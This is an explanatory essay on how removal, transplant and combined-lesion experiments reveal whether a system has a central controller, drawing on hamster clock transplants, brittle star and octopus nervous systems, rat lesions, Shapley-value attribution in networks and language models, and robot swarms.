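Both losses can happen together. *The circadian clock in the choroid plexus drives rhythms*, a 2024 study of the tissue that produces the fluid around the brain, measured rhythms in individual cell-sized spots. Without the SCN, far fewer spots had strong rhythms, and their timing was more scattered. There were only three mice in each group, but measuring individual spots made it possible to distinguish the two effects, which an average over the whole tissue could not do.

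### What four systems predict

Suppose we suspect that one particular part controls the system. The table covers systems with a single controller, systems with a *standby controller* that takes over if the acting controller fails, systems whose parts follow local rules, and systems whose parts all react independently to the same input.

| System | Remove the suspect | Remove a random part | Cut links | Give the suspect's place to a part with a different goal |
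|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single controller | The behaviour stops or fragments and does not recover | Little change, unless it happens to be the controller | Parts cut off from the controller stop or go their own way | The whole adopts the new goal |
| Controller with standby | A brief disturbance at most | Little change | Parts cut off from both controllers go their own way; if the cut separates the controllers, each may lead a group | The whole adopts the new goal, unless the standby detects a fault and takes over |
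| Local rules | Little change | Little change | The group splits along the cut, but each piece stays coordinated | The whole may shift, but no more than if any similar part had the new goal |
| Independent parts, one shared input | No change in the rest | No change in the rest | No change | Only the substitute behaves differently |

Removing the suspected controller distinguishes a system with a single controller from the other three kinds, but it can't tell those three apart because they all keep working. Replacing the suspect with one that has a new goal distinguishes systems with a controller from those without one, provided the experimenter also tries the new goal in an ordinary part. To distinguish local rules from a shared input, the experimenter can cut links or remove the input.

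Real systems can move between rows. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) describes groups of robots that switch from central control to local rules when central control becomes too demanding, and back again. The switch can happen in one crowded area while the rest of the group stays under central control. Removing the leader of such a group might trigger the switch. If the robots then kept working together, this would show that they can do so without a leader, but they might have been following one until it was removed.

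### Ten robots choose a direction

Ten robots always go left or right together, and robot 1 is the suspected leader. The experimenter removes it and checks whether the other nine still all go the same way.

If robot 1 was the sole leader, and the others toss coins without it, there are $2^9 = 512$ equally likely outcomes. In two of them, all nine agree. The chance of agreement is therefore

$$\frac{2}{2^9} = \frac{1}{256}$$

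Now suppose that robots copying their neighbours would agree 90% of the time. If the nine do agree, the evidence favours copying over a sole leader by

$$\frac{0.9}{1/256} \approx 230$$

The odds after the test also depend on the odds before it. Someone who thought a sole leader 100 times as likely as copying before the test should now think copying about 2.3 times as likely as a sole leader, not 230 times. If the nine had disagreed, the evidence would have favoured a sole leader by about 10 to 1.

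The figure of 230 also assumes that a robot on its own is equally likely to go left or right. If the left-hand corridor is brighter, for example, and a lone robot goes left 80% of the time, nine leaderless robots would agree about 13% of the time ($0.8^9 + 0.2^9$), and the ratio would drop to about 7. If each robot goes left 99% of the time, agreement hardly favours either explanation. It therefore helps to test each robot alone first, to measure how often it goes left.

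Suppose the group would stay in agreement 90% of the time after the leader is removed, whether a standby leader takes over or members copy one another. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is then 1, so repeating the test cannot distinguish them. The experimenter would have to remove the leader and the standby together, or use a different test.

Removing a random robot is a poor way to find a leader, because it hits the leader only one time in ten. If the followers always obey, the nine remaining robots will agree with probability

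$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{256} \approx 0.9004$$

This is almost exactly the 90% expected of the copying robots. Random removals, each starting from the full group, would need 29 trials for a 95% chance of removing the leader at least once. Removing each robot in turn is certain to include the leader and takes ten trials.

For a replacement test, the experimenter swaps robot 1 for a substitute that heads for a side chosen by coin toss in each trial. If the group ignores the substitute but still moves together, the chance that it goes the same way as the substitute ten times running is 1 in 1,024. If the substitute has inherited control, the group should follow every time, whether or not there is a standby. Robots that copy their neighbours might also follow, since a robot that keeps its heading regardless of the others can pull them along. The experimenter should therefore repeat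 the trials with the fixed goal given to an ordinary robot instead. If the group follows whichever robot has the fixed goal, robot 1's position is not special.

### The hamster transplants

If removing a part stops a behaviour, the behaviour needed that part, but perhaps only in the way a robot needs its battery. The robot stops without one, but swapping in a different battery doesn't change where it goes. If a substitute part changes what the system does, and the change matches something specific to the substitute, then the part was supplying information and not just keeping the system running.

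Ralph, Foster and colleagues ran this test on the SCN in *Transplanted suprachiasmatic nucleus determines circadian period* (1990). In constant conditions, normal hamsters have a daily cycle of about 24 hours, those with one copy of the *tau* mutation about 22, and those with two copies about 20. The researchers destroyed a hamster's SCN, which left it without a rhythm, then implanted SCN tissue from a hamster with a different cycle length. Menaker (1994), in *Control of Circadian Behavior by Transplanted Suprachiasmatic Nuclei*, reports that the restored rhythm always had the donor's cycle length, whichever genotype was the donor.

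Transplanting in both directions helps rule out an effect of the operation itself. If surgery had shortened the cycle, that could have explained why normal hamsters with mutant tissue had shorter cycles, but not why mutants with normal tissue had longer ones. According to Hunter and Bechtold, SCN grafts restored the rhythm of clock genes in the livers of hamsters that had lost their own SCN, but comparison grafts from the cerebral cortex did not. *Circadian rhythms revealed* gives a success rate of about 80% for restoring rhythms with grafts. The failures do little to weaken the result, because a graft may fail to take, and the evidence is the period of the rhythms that returned.

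In the Los Angeles Times' *Waking to the Idea that Our Timeclocks Are in Our Brain*, Menaker called the experiments "very clean". However, his prediction that the graft would also transfer the donor's phase (the point its clock had reached in the cycle) was wrong. Grafts from the same litter gave similar phases, but these matched neither the light cycle of the donors' mother nor the time of the operation. Menaker suspected that something in the procedure had shifted the young clocks.

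In another experiment, Menaker and a colleague destroyed only part of a normal hamster's SCN and added tissue from a mutant with a 20-hour rhythm. The animal's activity then showed both the normal and the 20-hour rhythm. Neither clock had replaced the other, so two clocks can share control of a single behaviour.

Genetic methods can now do something similar without surgery. The mice in *Circadian Chimeric Mice Reveal an Interplay* carried the 20-hour mutation, but the researchers removed it from the SCN. The SCN then ran on a cycle of about 24 hours, and so did the animals' activity. *Time-Restricted G-Protein Signaling Pathways via GPR176, Gz, and RGS16* describes a more extreme case, in which a normal SCN gave a daily activity rhythm to mice with no other working clock in their bodies.

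These results are strong evidence that the SCN sets the period of activity and rest, but much weaker evidence that it runs the clocks in the rest of the body. In experiments by Yoo and colleagues, isolated liver and lung tissue kept time in dishes for 20 days. Periods differed between tissues, from 22.2 hours for the cornea to 24.8 for the kidney. Destroying the SCN beforehand did not change these periods, only how well the clocks stayed synchronized. Yoo and colleagues concluded that the SCN mainly coordinates these clocks and does not drive them. They could not be sure that tissues in a living mouse behave the same way, but Bechtel describes later recordings from freely moving mice in which the liver's clock kept going without an SCN.

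When researchers fed rodents only during the day, when they normally sleep, the liver's clock shifted by ten hours within two days. The lungs' clock had shifted by six hours after a week, and the SCN did not shift. The liver adjusts faster in animals without an SCN, which suggests that the SCN normally slows the adjustment. Bechtel argues from findings like these that the body's clocks form a network with no clock in overall control, in which the SCN's specialty is responding to light. Hunter and Bechtold, however, describe the system as hierarchical and the SCN as its dominant clock. They disagree partly about how independent a clock can be and still count as a follower.

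A central controller must, by definition, also gather information from the rest of the system, and it is unclear how well the SCN does this. The SCN has receptors for hormones that signal hunger and fat, and nerve fibres reach it from the arcuate nucleus, but Bechtel acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how much these affect its timekeeping.

Even a successful transplant may not restore rhythms in every organ. *The cost of circadian desynchrony* notes that SCN grafts restored daily rhythms of gene activity in the liver and kidneys but not in the heart or spleen. A researcher who had looked only at hearts would have concluded that the transplant had no effect.

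## Removal tests on animals

The SCN was an obvious candidate for the body's main clock, but no part of a brittle star stands out as a central controller. The animal has five identical arms around a small disc and no brain, yet it can move quickly away from a predator or towards food. A nerve runs along each arm, and a ring of nerve tissue around the mouth connects the five nerves. When the animal walks, one arm usually points forwards, the two next to it row and the other two trail behind. It can change direction without turning its body because the arms can swap roles.

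### Cutting the nerve ring

Biologists' suggestions for what the ring does range from acting as a central processing unit to simply connecting neighbouring arms, according to Clark, Kanauchi and colleagues in *Insights into the Control Setup underlying the Resilient Decentralized Locomotion*. To find out what it does, they varied where they cut the ring and how many cuts they made.

*Decentralized Control Mechanism for Determination of Moving Direction in Brittle Stars* (Kano, Kanauchi and colleagues, 2019) describes four of these experiments. In each, the researchers watched an intact animal for ten minutes, cut its ring and watched for ten more. In two, they also put potassium chloride solution, an irritant, on one arm.

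| Cuts in the ring | Arms still connected | Irritant | What the animals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | All five | None | Tended to move away from the cut |
| Two | A pair and a trio | None | The pair often pulled one way and the trio the opposite way |
| Five | None | On one arm | Did not walk; only the treated arm responded |
| Two, on either side of one arm | Four | On one of the four | The four moved away from the irritant together; the isolated arm did not help |

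One cut to a brittle star's nerve ring does not isolate any arm, because signals can still go the other way round. *The function of the ophiuroid nerve ring* (Clark and colleagues, 2019) found that signals do take this route, and that animals were more likely to walk in a coordinated way when more of their arms were still connected.

The animal that pulled in two directions is the most informative. After two cuts, each piece coordinated its own arms and set off in a different direction, as expected from a system of local rules. If a single controller sat in the ring or in one of the arms, it would have ended up in only one piece. That piece should have walked, and the other should have stopped or flailed. A standby controller in the second piece could also explain the result, but explaining coordination in whichever arms stay connected would require a potential controller in almost every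 arm, which is hard to distinguish from distributed control.

This split is less well documented than the other results. Kano and colleagues say it happened often but give no count, and it is the only one of the four cases whose data did not come from the study by Clark and colleagues.

Cutting links can fragment behaviour even where there is no controller, so a brittle star that tries to walk in two directions after a cut has not necessarily lost a control centre. Fragmentation is primarily evidence of integration, meaning that what each arm did before the cut depended on signals from the others. Evidence for a centre would require one piece to keep working and the other to stop, with the working piece always containing the same suspected part, wherever the experimenter cut.

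Biologists describe the brittle star's nervous system in different ways. *The complex simplicity of the brittle star nervous system* calls the arms "centrally controlled", whereas Clark (2019) concludes in *Ophiuroid locomotion from fundamental structures to integrated systems* that the nerve ring is not like a central control centre, although the arms need it to coordinate. The two may disagree less than it seems if "centrally" only means that the signals pass through the middle of the animal. The ring does more than carry signals, though. Wakita notes that it also contains clusters of nerve cell bodies, which control some organs.

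### Five water tanks

Kano and colleagues had already built a robot that kept walking after it lost arms, much as a brittle star does. But a central command set the robot's direction. Removing its arms could not have revealed this, because the command was not in an arm.

Their 2019 model does without the command. It gives each arm $i$ a number $a_i$, which they compare to the water level in a tank. Tubes connect the five tanks in a ring, and the body heads towards the arms with the highest levels. The levels change according to

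$$\tau \frac{da_i}{dt} = \bar{a}_i - a_i + D(a_{i-1} + a_{i+1} - 2a_i)$$

The time constant $\tau$, 0.2 seconds in the simulations, sets how quickly the levels respond. The term $\bar{a}_i - a_i$ pulls each level towards its target, $\bar{a}_i = c_0 + s_i$, where $c_0$ is the same for every arm and $s_i$ is positive if the arm touches something attractive and negative if it touches something unpleasant. The last term is the flow through the tubes. Water runs into a tank if the two neighbouring tanks are fuller on average, and out if they are emptier. $D$ depends on the width of the tubes. The rule is local because each arm responds only to its own surroundings and its two neighbours.

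The levels determine which way an arm pushes. Each arm first moves at random until it senses the ground pushing back. If the push comes from the side of a neighbour with a lower level, it will help drive the body towards higher levels, so the arm presses harder. Otherwise, the arm does nothing.

In the model, the equation for an arm that has lost a neighbour uses zero in place of that neighbour's level, as if water were leaking from the severed tube. If the cut is between arms 5 and 1, and $c_0 = 1$ and $D = 1000$, the values Kano and colleagues used, the levels of arms 1 to 5 settle almost exactly in the ratio 5 : 8 : 9 : 8 : 5. Arm 3, opposite the cut, has the highest level, so the animal moves away from the cut. After two cuts that separate the arms into a pair and a trio, the levels on the same scale are 2 and 2 in the pair, and 3, 4 and 3 in the trio. The trio moves in the direction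 of its middle arm, and the pair moves in the opposite direction.

The simulated animal behaved like the real one in most respects, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Kano and colleagues built the model after seeing how the animals behaved, and found its settings by trial and error. The result also depends heavily on the leak. If a cut only closed the tube, every level would stay at $c_0$ and the simulated animal would have no preferred direction after one cut. Perhaps real brittle stars move away from a cut because it injures the tissue there, not because a link is missing. A wound of the same size that left the ring intact would help to separate these explanations.

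The model also gets isolated arms wrong. They looked relaxed in the animals but kept pushing against the ground in the simulation. An isolated arm in the model has a zero on both sides, so its own level is always higher than its neighbours' and a push from either side counts as helpful. Real arms may need signals from other arms to become active.

Other local rules can produce similar walking. *A general model of locomotion of brittle stars with a variable number of arms* describes a species that can have four, five, six or seven. When researchers touched one arm, an arm two places away took the lead, however many arms the animal had. In the paper's model, a signal runs round the ring from the touched arm. A simple extension of Kano's model does not fit this species, because in an animal with six or seven arms the water tanks would favour the arms farthest from the touch, which are three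 places away. Marzougui, Adriaens and Wyffels (2026), in *Decentralized neural dynamics and sensory constraints shape brittle star locomotion*, trained a simulated brittle star to walk, with a small neural network for each arm. The networks developed their own rhythms, and links through the ring kept them in step. The cutting experiments are good evidence that the arms coordinate through their links, but much weaker evidence for any one of these models.

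### Numbing the arms

Matsuzaka, Sato and colleagues (2017), in *Non-centralized and functionally localized nervous system of ophiuroids*, reversibly numbed parts of brittle stars' bodies with powdered menthol. The numbness lasted at least half an hour, and the treatment didn't change the animals' weight or balance. Surgery, by contrast, often made them shed their arms.

Two animals with discs numbed by menthol did not walk, even when touched. But when a piece of dried shrimp brushed against an arm, the arm grasped it and tried to bring it to the mouth, so the menthol had not paralysed the arms. Numbing the nerve ring would stop walking if the ring were a central controller, but it also blocks every link between the arms, and cutting all those links stops walking too. The test therefore cannot show whether the ring controls the arms or only connects them. The menthol probably also reached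 the base of each arm's nerve, and drilling into the nerves there stopped walking even with the ring intact.

The team then numbed the middle of the arms, the part that touches the floor during walking. With all five arms numbed, each arm still moved, but the arms no longer worked together. Some animals strayed from the corner of the tank towards the open centre, which brittle stars normally avoid. When the researchers left one arm unnumbed, all three animals they tested could coordinate their arms. In two, the unnumbed arm led 88% and 86% of the time. In the third, which belonged to another species, it led 33% of the time and a numbed neighbour led the rest.

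Any arm can lead in an intact animal, so the experimenters may have made the unnumbed arm the leader by leaving it the only one with normal feeling. Someone who watched only the first two animals could mistake that arm for a controller. Like the fast pigeon at the front of a flock, an arm can lead because of a difference unrelated to any special place in the wiring.

Silencing a part can also do more harm than removing it. Matsuzaka and colleagues studied one animal that had lost its coordination after all its arms were numbed in the middle. When they cut off each arm just above the numb stretch, the animal started rowing with its stumps. When they numbed the ends of the stumps, it lost its coordination again. They think the arms need to feel the floor to coordinate. The numb stretch had kept the part of each arm that still had feeling off the floor, and amputation brought that part back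 into contact.

All these groups were small, and the researchers warn that menthol probably silences many types of neuron at once. No one had yet studied its effects on the neurons of brittle stars and their relatives.

### Rats without a medial prefrontal cortex

Many neuroscientists regard the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the mammalian brain, as central to *cognitive control*, which means using one kind of information while ignoring another that competes with it. In *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex*, Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues (2025) compared two hypotheses. The "central-computation" hypothesis is that this region is essential for the computations that cognitive control requires. The "local-computation" hypothesis is that other regions can perform these computations for the kinds of information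 they specialise in.

In the test, each rat was placed on a round platform that turned once a minute, and it got a mild shock if it entered one 60-degree sector. The sector stayed fixed in the room, so the rat had to go by landmarks in the room and ignore cues that turned with the platform, such as smells. In earlier experiments, disrupting the hippocampus, a region that matters for spatial memory, impaired rats' performance on a turning platform, but not when shallow water hid the platform's cues. This suggests that ignoring those cues is an important part of the task.

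Park and colleagues injected a toxin into the medial prefrontal cortex of ten rats. Eight others had the same surgery with a harmless solution, and the experimenters working with the rats did not know which ones had received the toxin. The rats trained for two days, took a memory test on the third, then trained for two more sessions, a day apart, with the shock zone moved to the opposite side.

The lesioned rats learned to avoid the first zone about as well as the comparison rats and still remembered it a day later. When the zone moved, both groups learned its new location during the first session. In the first five minutes of the next day's session, all eight comparison rats entered the new zone less often than they had at the start of the previous session, but only six of the ten lesioned rats did.

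The researchers recorded from the hippocampus in another six rats, three with lesions and three without. When a rat is on a turning platform, cells in its hippocampus alternate every few seconds between tracking its position in the room and its position on the platform. In both groups, the cells tracked room position more often near the original shock zone and platform position more often farther away. But the lesion did change some activity in the hippocampus. Before training, the cells' firing varied about half as much in lesioned rats as in the others. After the zone moved, the overall balance between tracking room and platform position changed only in the lesioned group.

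The damage also affected other parts of the brain. In eight brains from each group, the researchers measured an enzyme that reflects how active brain tissue usually is. Of 14 regions outside the lesion, only part of the amygdala differed in average level between the groups. But levels were significantly correlated in 15 of the 91 pairs of regions in the comparison group and in 7 in the lesioned group. Remote effects like these complicate many lesion studies.

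#### What 18 rats can rule out

Finding no significant difference between two small groups does not show that they are the same. In the first part of training, the groups were almost identical in how often they entered the shock zone. But with ten rats in one group and eight in the other, a 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about one standard deviation in each direction:

$$2.12 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{8}} \approx 1.0$$

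If the lesion worsened rats' performance by one standard deviation, the average lesioned rat would do worse than about 84% of healthy ones. The experiment therefore rules out a very large deficit but not a moderate one.

The lesioned rats still learned, which is the better evidence against the central-computation hypothesis. If the region were essential, they should have made little progress, but they improved clearly between the first and second days of training (p = 0.001). This leaves open a weaker hypothesis, that the region helps rats learn but they can learn without it.

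A null result also depends on the removal having worked. Examining the brains confirmed the damage, and the trouble with relearning suggests that it mattered, though the evidence for this is thinner. If the lesion had no effect on relearning, the four rats that failed to improve would be a random draw from the 18. The chance that all four would come from the lesioned group is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{4}}{\binom{18}{4}} = \frac{210}{3060} \approx 0.07$$

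The healthy rats also improved more (p = 0.03), but the groups did not differ significantly over the two sessions as a whole.

The rats had at least a week to recover from surgery, so other regions may have taken over. Park and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which temporarily silencing the medial prefrontal cortex with a drug also left avoidance intact, even though the brain had much less time to reorganise. They add that even if other regions had compensated, the central-computation hypothesis would be false, because those regions would then be doing the computations. This is a fair reply to the claim that the medial prefrontal cortex is essential, but that region might still normally direct the task, with others taking over when it can't.

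"Local" also means something different here than in a brittle star. It means elsewhere in the brain, and the hippocampus could still be the controller for this task. The study mainly weakens the case that the medial prefrontal cortex controls one kind of behaviour. Park and colleagues suggest that this region is important for choosing between memories, such as the old and new locations of the shock. Like the two proposed executives in the fly's brain, it may supervise only some of what the animal does.

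### Octopus arms with and without a brain

About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, 350 million of them according to *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* (Sivitilli, Smith and Gire, 2022). The suckers alone have some 18 million sensory neurons, but only about 140,000 nerve fibres carry information from the arms to the brain, so the brain cannot receive everything the suckers sense. About 32,000 fibres carry commands back. A ring of nerve tissue also connects the eight arms without going through the brain.

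Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001), in *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, cut the connection between arm and brain, then stimulated the arm by touch or electricity. It extended in almost exactly the way it does in an intact animal. According to Sivitilli and colleagues, arms without a brain can also probe, grip with their suckers and recoil from unpleasant things. Key and Brown (2018), in *Designing Brains for Pain*, describe severed arms that accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in quinine. (They use such experiments to argue that octopuses do not feel pain, which is a separate and disputed question.)

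So the circuits for these movements are in the arm. But in the extension experiments, the researchers chose when the arm moved, and in a living octopus the brain may make that choice. Some reflexes also need the brain. Octopuses pull an arm back when a bright light shines on its tip. *Touchy octopuses pull arms back when they feel light* reports that anaesthetised octopuses no longer did this once the arm was disconnected from the brain, though the arm still reacted to a gentle pinch. An experimenter who tested only pinches would have missed the brain's role.

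Removing different parts of an octopus's brain has very different effects. In experiments that Key and Brown review, researchers blinded octopuses and gave them objects to feel with an arm. The octopuses got a piece of fish for accepting one kind of object and an electric shock for accepting the other. The upper brain, which lies above the gullet, includes centres for movement and a group of lobes called the inferior frontal system.

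| Part removed | Can it walk and swim? | Can it learn to reject the shock object? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole upper brain | No | No |
| The upper brain except the inferior frontal system | No | Yes |
| Only the inferior frontal system | Yes | No |

The last two rows form a double dissociation, in which each removal spares the ability that the other destroys. This pattern is unlikely to arise just because one task is harder than the other, or because any large enough injury would have the same effect. An octopus without its inferior frontal system swam away after a shock but kept holding the object that had delivered the shock. The brain can therefore have separate centres for different behaviours, a conclusion that no single row could support.

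Removing more of the nervous system does not always impair an arm more. A severed arm can reject a quinine-soaked sardine, but an attached arm cannot reject objects once the octopus has lost its upper brain. If the surgeon spares the inferior frontal system, the arm can still reject them. Key and Brown conclude that the lower brain suppresses the arm's reflex and the inferior frontal system promotes it. Removing only the upper brain leaves the suppression in place, while severing the arm removes both influences.

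The arms can also coordinate to some extent without the brain. Sivitilli and colleagues describe how an arm turns towards a spot touched on its neighbour, even if neither arm is connected to the brain. If researchers cut an arm's links to the ring that joins the arms, that arm coordinates less well with the others when the octopus crawls. An octopus therefore has something like the brittle star's network beneath its brain.

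How precisely the brain controls this network is less clear. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes experiments in which electrically stimulating the brain's highest movement centres could make several arms move in the same way but could not move one chosen arm. This is consistent with the brain sending a general command, such as "reach", and leaving the details to the arms. But in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020) trained octopuses to guide a single arm through a maze with two branches, and concluded that this required the brain to use information from that arm. The brain thus uses information from an arm to influence what that arm does next, as a central controller should, even though the arm can work out much of the movement itself. The stimulation experiments may have failed to move a single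 arm because an electrode excites many neurons at once, unlike the brain's own signals.

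## Removing parts in combination

Rats can learn to avoid a shock without a medial prefrontal cortex, but perhaps only because another region takes over. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove both regions from the same animals. A system has *redundancy* when several parts can each do the same job, so that losing one has little effect. If an aeroplane can fly on either of its two engines, shutting them down one at a time will wrongly suggest that it needs neither. Shutting down engines in pairs will be just as misleading if the aeroplane has three and can fly on any one of them.

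Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, measured how much single removals miss. They used a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes, which predicts how well yeast would grow when genes are deleted. Deleting one gene at a time identified 131 genes that contribute to growth, and deleting genes in combination identified 215. Most of the extra genes mattered little, since the 101 genes that yeast cannot grow without accounted for about 95% of the total contribution. Single deletions did much worse when the researchers looked separately at the 41 ingredients a yeast cell has to make, identifying only 20% of the genes involved for some ingredients.

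Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. Without its 101 essential genes, the model still has about 134,000 pairs of genes and nearly 3 billion sets of four. From a sample of 2 million sets of four, the researchers estimated that about 200,000 were lethal to delete even though no smaller set within them was. Even a complete list of lethal sets would not show how much each gene matters.

### Dividing the credit

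The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way of dividing the proceeds of teamwork among the members of the team. To apply it to a system of parts, start with all the parts removed and put them back one at a time in a random order. Whenever putting a part back changes how well the system works, credit that part with the change. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

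$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ runs through all $n!$ orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$ in order $R$, and $v(S)$ is how well the system works when only the parts in $S$ are present.

Suppose a behaviour occurs if part M and at least one of parts A and B are present. Removing one part at a time gives M a score of 1, because the behaviour stops without it, and gives A and B a score of 0. The Shapley value takes all six orders into account:

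| Order of putting parts back | Part that starts the behaviour |
|---|---|
| A, B, M | M |
| B, A, M | M |
| A, M, B | M |
| B, M, A | M |
| M, A, B | A |
| M, B, A | B |

M gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its value is 2/3. A and B get 1/6 each, so they no longer look useless. The three values add up to 1, which is the performance of the whole system.

But M may be only a muscle, and A and B two nerve centres that can each make it contract. M would then have the highest Shapley value but control nothing, because the Shapley value measures contribution, not control.

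More backups make this worse. If there are $k$ interchangeable nerve centres, M gets the credit unless it comes first, which happens in one order out of every $k+1$. The centres share what is left:

$$\varphi_M = \frac{k}{k+1}, \qquad \varphi_{\text{centre}} = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

With nine centres, the muscle scores 0.9 and each centre about 0.011. A controller with enough standbys will therefore look almost irrelevant.

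According to *Neuron Shapley* (2020), the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that meets several fairness conditions. For example, parts that do the same job must get equal credit, and a part that never makes a difference must get none. These conditions are sensible for sharing a reward, but they do not make the value a measure of how much one part controls the others.

### From laser surgery to language models

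*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) argued that single lesions are inadequate even for simple nervous systems. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, which calculates Shapley values from experiments that disable several parts at once. The paper tried the method on a model of the neurons that control swimming in lampreys, and on experiments that cooled regions of cats' brains to switch them off temporarily.

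The main obstacle is the number of experiments. Each part can be present or absent, so $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations: 1,024 for ten parts and about a million for twenty. (There are far more orders than that, but performance depends only on which parts are present, not on the order in which they went back.)

Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used a statistical model to predict the results of combinations that had not been tested. Other researchers had used a laser to destroy pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, then tested how well the worms could find various chemicals. Those experiments covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs. Kaufman and colleagues fitted their model to those 31 and predicted the other 225. One pair of neurons, called ASE, contributed most to finding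 all four of the chemicals they analysed. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that worms did better on average without it. This fits later experiments in which ASH helped worms to avoid toxic chemicals.

When the researchers left out each known result in turn and predicted it from the rest, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variation. They argue that prediction errors tend to cancel out in the average. That is true only if the errors are not biased in one direction, which is hard to check for untested kinds of combination.

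Brain damage in people is another source of combined removals. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* divides the brain into 150 regions, plus one for everything else, and applies the same analysis. But researchers cannot choose which regions a stroke damages. If two regions share an artery and are usually damaged together, the data will contain little information about what each contributes alone.

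With software, an experimenter can run many more combinations and estimate the values from a random sample of orders. In the example with one muscle and two nerve centres, each order gives M a credit of 0 or 1. After 1,000 random orders, the standard error of its value would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3}}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

This is precise enough for most purposes, and the formula does not include the number of parts. Each order still takes about as many measurements as there are parts. *Neuron Shapley* reduces the number of measurements by using the results so far to decide what to sample next.

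Dixit et al. (2025), in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, applied the analysis to artificial networks as large as Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. Mixtral contains 256 subnetworks called "experts" and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The experts can be removed in about $10^{77}$ combinations, so an experimenter can test only a tiny fraction.

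An expert with a high value would be worth studying more closely, but like a muscle, it could be necessary for the output without controlling it. The version of the method that Dixit et al. use calculates a unit's contribution to each part of the output separately, such as each pixel of an image, so it can distinguish a unit that affects the whole image from one that affects a single corner.

Another approach avoids removals altogether. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, analysed a toy network that receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $a + b - ab$. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input drops to zero. Removing one input at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. Liu and colleagues instead raise both inputs gradually from zero and add up how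 strongly the output responds to each along the way. For $a$, this comes to

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the level both inputs have reached. The Shapley value is also 1/2. Their method does the same for each path through a network, where testing a single path among $k$ by removal would take $2^{k-1}$ comparisons. The two methods need not agree in other networks, however, and a calculation on the intact network cannot reveal how it would respond to damage. In language models, as Liu and colleagues note, other components often compensate when researchers disable one.

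### Measuring how pairs interact

Shapley values alone cannot show that two parts back each other up. Imagine three workers who never affect one another and produce 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 of a factory's output. Their values would be exactly the same as those of A, B and M. To tell the two cases apart, Kaufman and colleagues describe a measure of interaction between parts $i$ and $j$:

$$I_{ij} = \varphi_{(ij)} - \varphi_{i\,|\,\text{no }j} - \varphi_{j\,|\,\text{no }i}$$

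The first term is the value of $i$ and $j$ together, treated as one part. The other two terms are the value of $i$ in a system without $j$ and the value of $j$ in a system without $i$.

For the two nerve centres, the interaction is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2. The negative sign indicates redundancy, since either centre can do the job alone and having both adds nothing. For A and M, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 1/2 = +1/2, because they achieve more together than separately. For any two of the factory workers, it is zero.

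A negative interaction can also mean that two parts work against each other. The interaction between ASE and ASH in the worms was negative for three of the four chemicals. Kaufman and colleagues take this to mean that each suppresses the other's contribution, so it would be a mistake to call these neurons backups for each other.

Sometimes a second removal repairs the damage from the first. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. Yet removing the whole neuron, including that connection and ten others, did no harm.

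The player did nothing when neuron 0 was the most active output. An input neuron excited neuron 0, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without this self-connection, neuron 0 was often the most active output, so the player froze. Cutting the link from the input neuron as well restored the score, because nothing was exciting neuron 0. Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery after a second lesion a Sprague effect, and first described it in cats. Severed octopus arms, which the lower brain no longer suppresses, may be a similar case.

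The analysis of combined removals ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron, although the network played just as well without it. Both results can hold because the Shapley value averages a neuron's effect over many damaged versions of the network, most of which would never occur in practice. The Shapley analysis led the researchers to the mechanism, which removing one neuron at a time had missed. But removing neuron 0 alone better predicts what will happen if only that neuron fails.

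### Removing a leader and then its successor

These methods assume that a given set of parts always performs equally well. That holds for a network with fixed connections, but not for a system with a standby controller, which needs time to take over. The leader looks essential if the experimenter measures performance straight after removing it, but redundant once the standby has taken over. A better test is to remove the leader, wait, remove its successor, and record how far performance dips and how long it takes to recover each time.

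Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, built a swarm with replaceable leaders. Every robot runs the same program and starts as the "brain" of a group of one. When two groups meet, their brains compare, for example, how many robots are in each group, and the brain of the smaller group joins the larger group as a subordinate. These mergers produce a tree with a single brain at the top. Robots send what they sense up the tree and instructions down it, exchanging messages only with robots nearby. The brain is therefore a central controller, and if it fails, the nearest robot replaces it and keeps the same goals.

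The researchers switched off the robot acting as the brain in a group of real robots, and another robot took over immediately. They also simulated swarms of 65 robots in which each robot, including the brain, had either a one-in-three or a two-in-three chance of failing. In all 100 trials, the surviving robots that could still move reorganised and settled back into formation.

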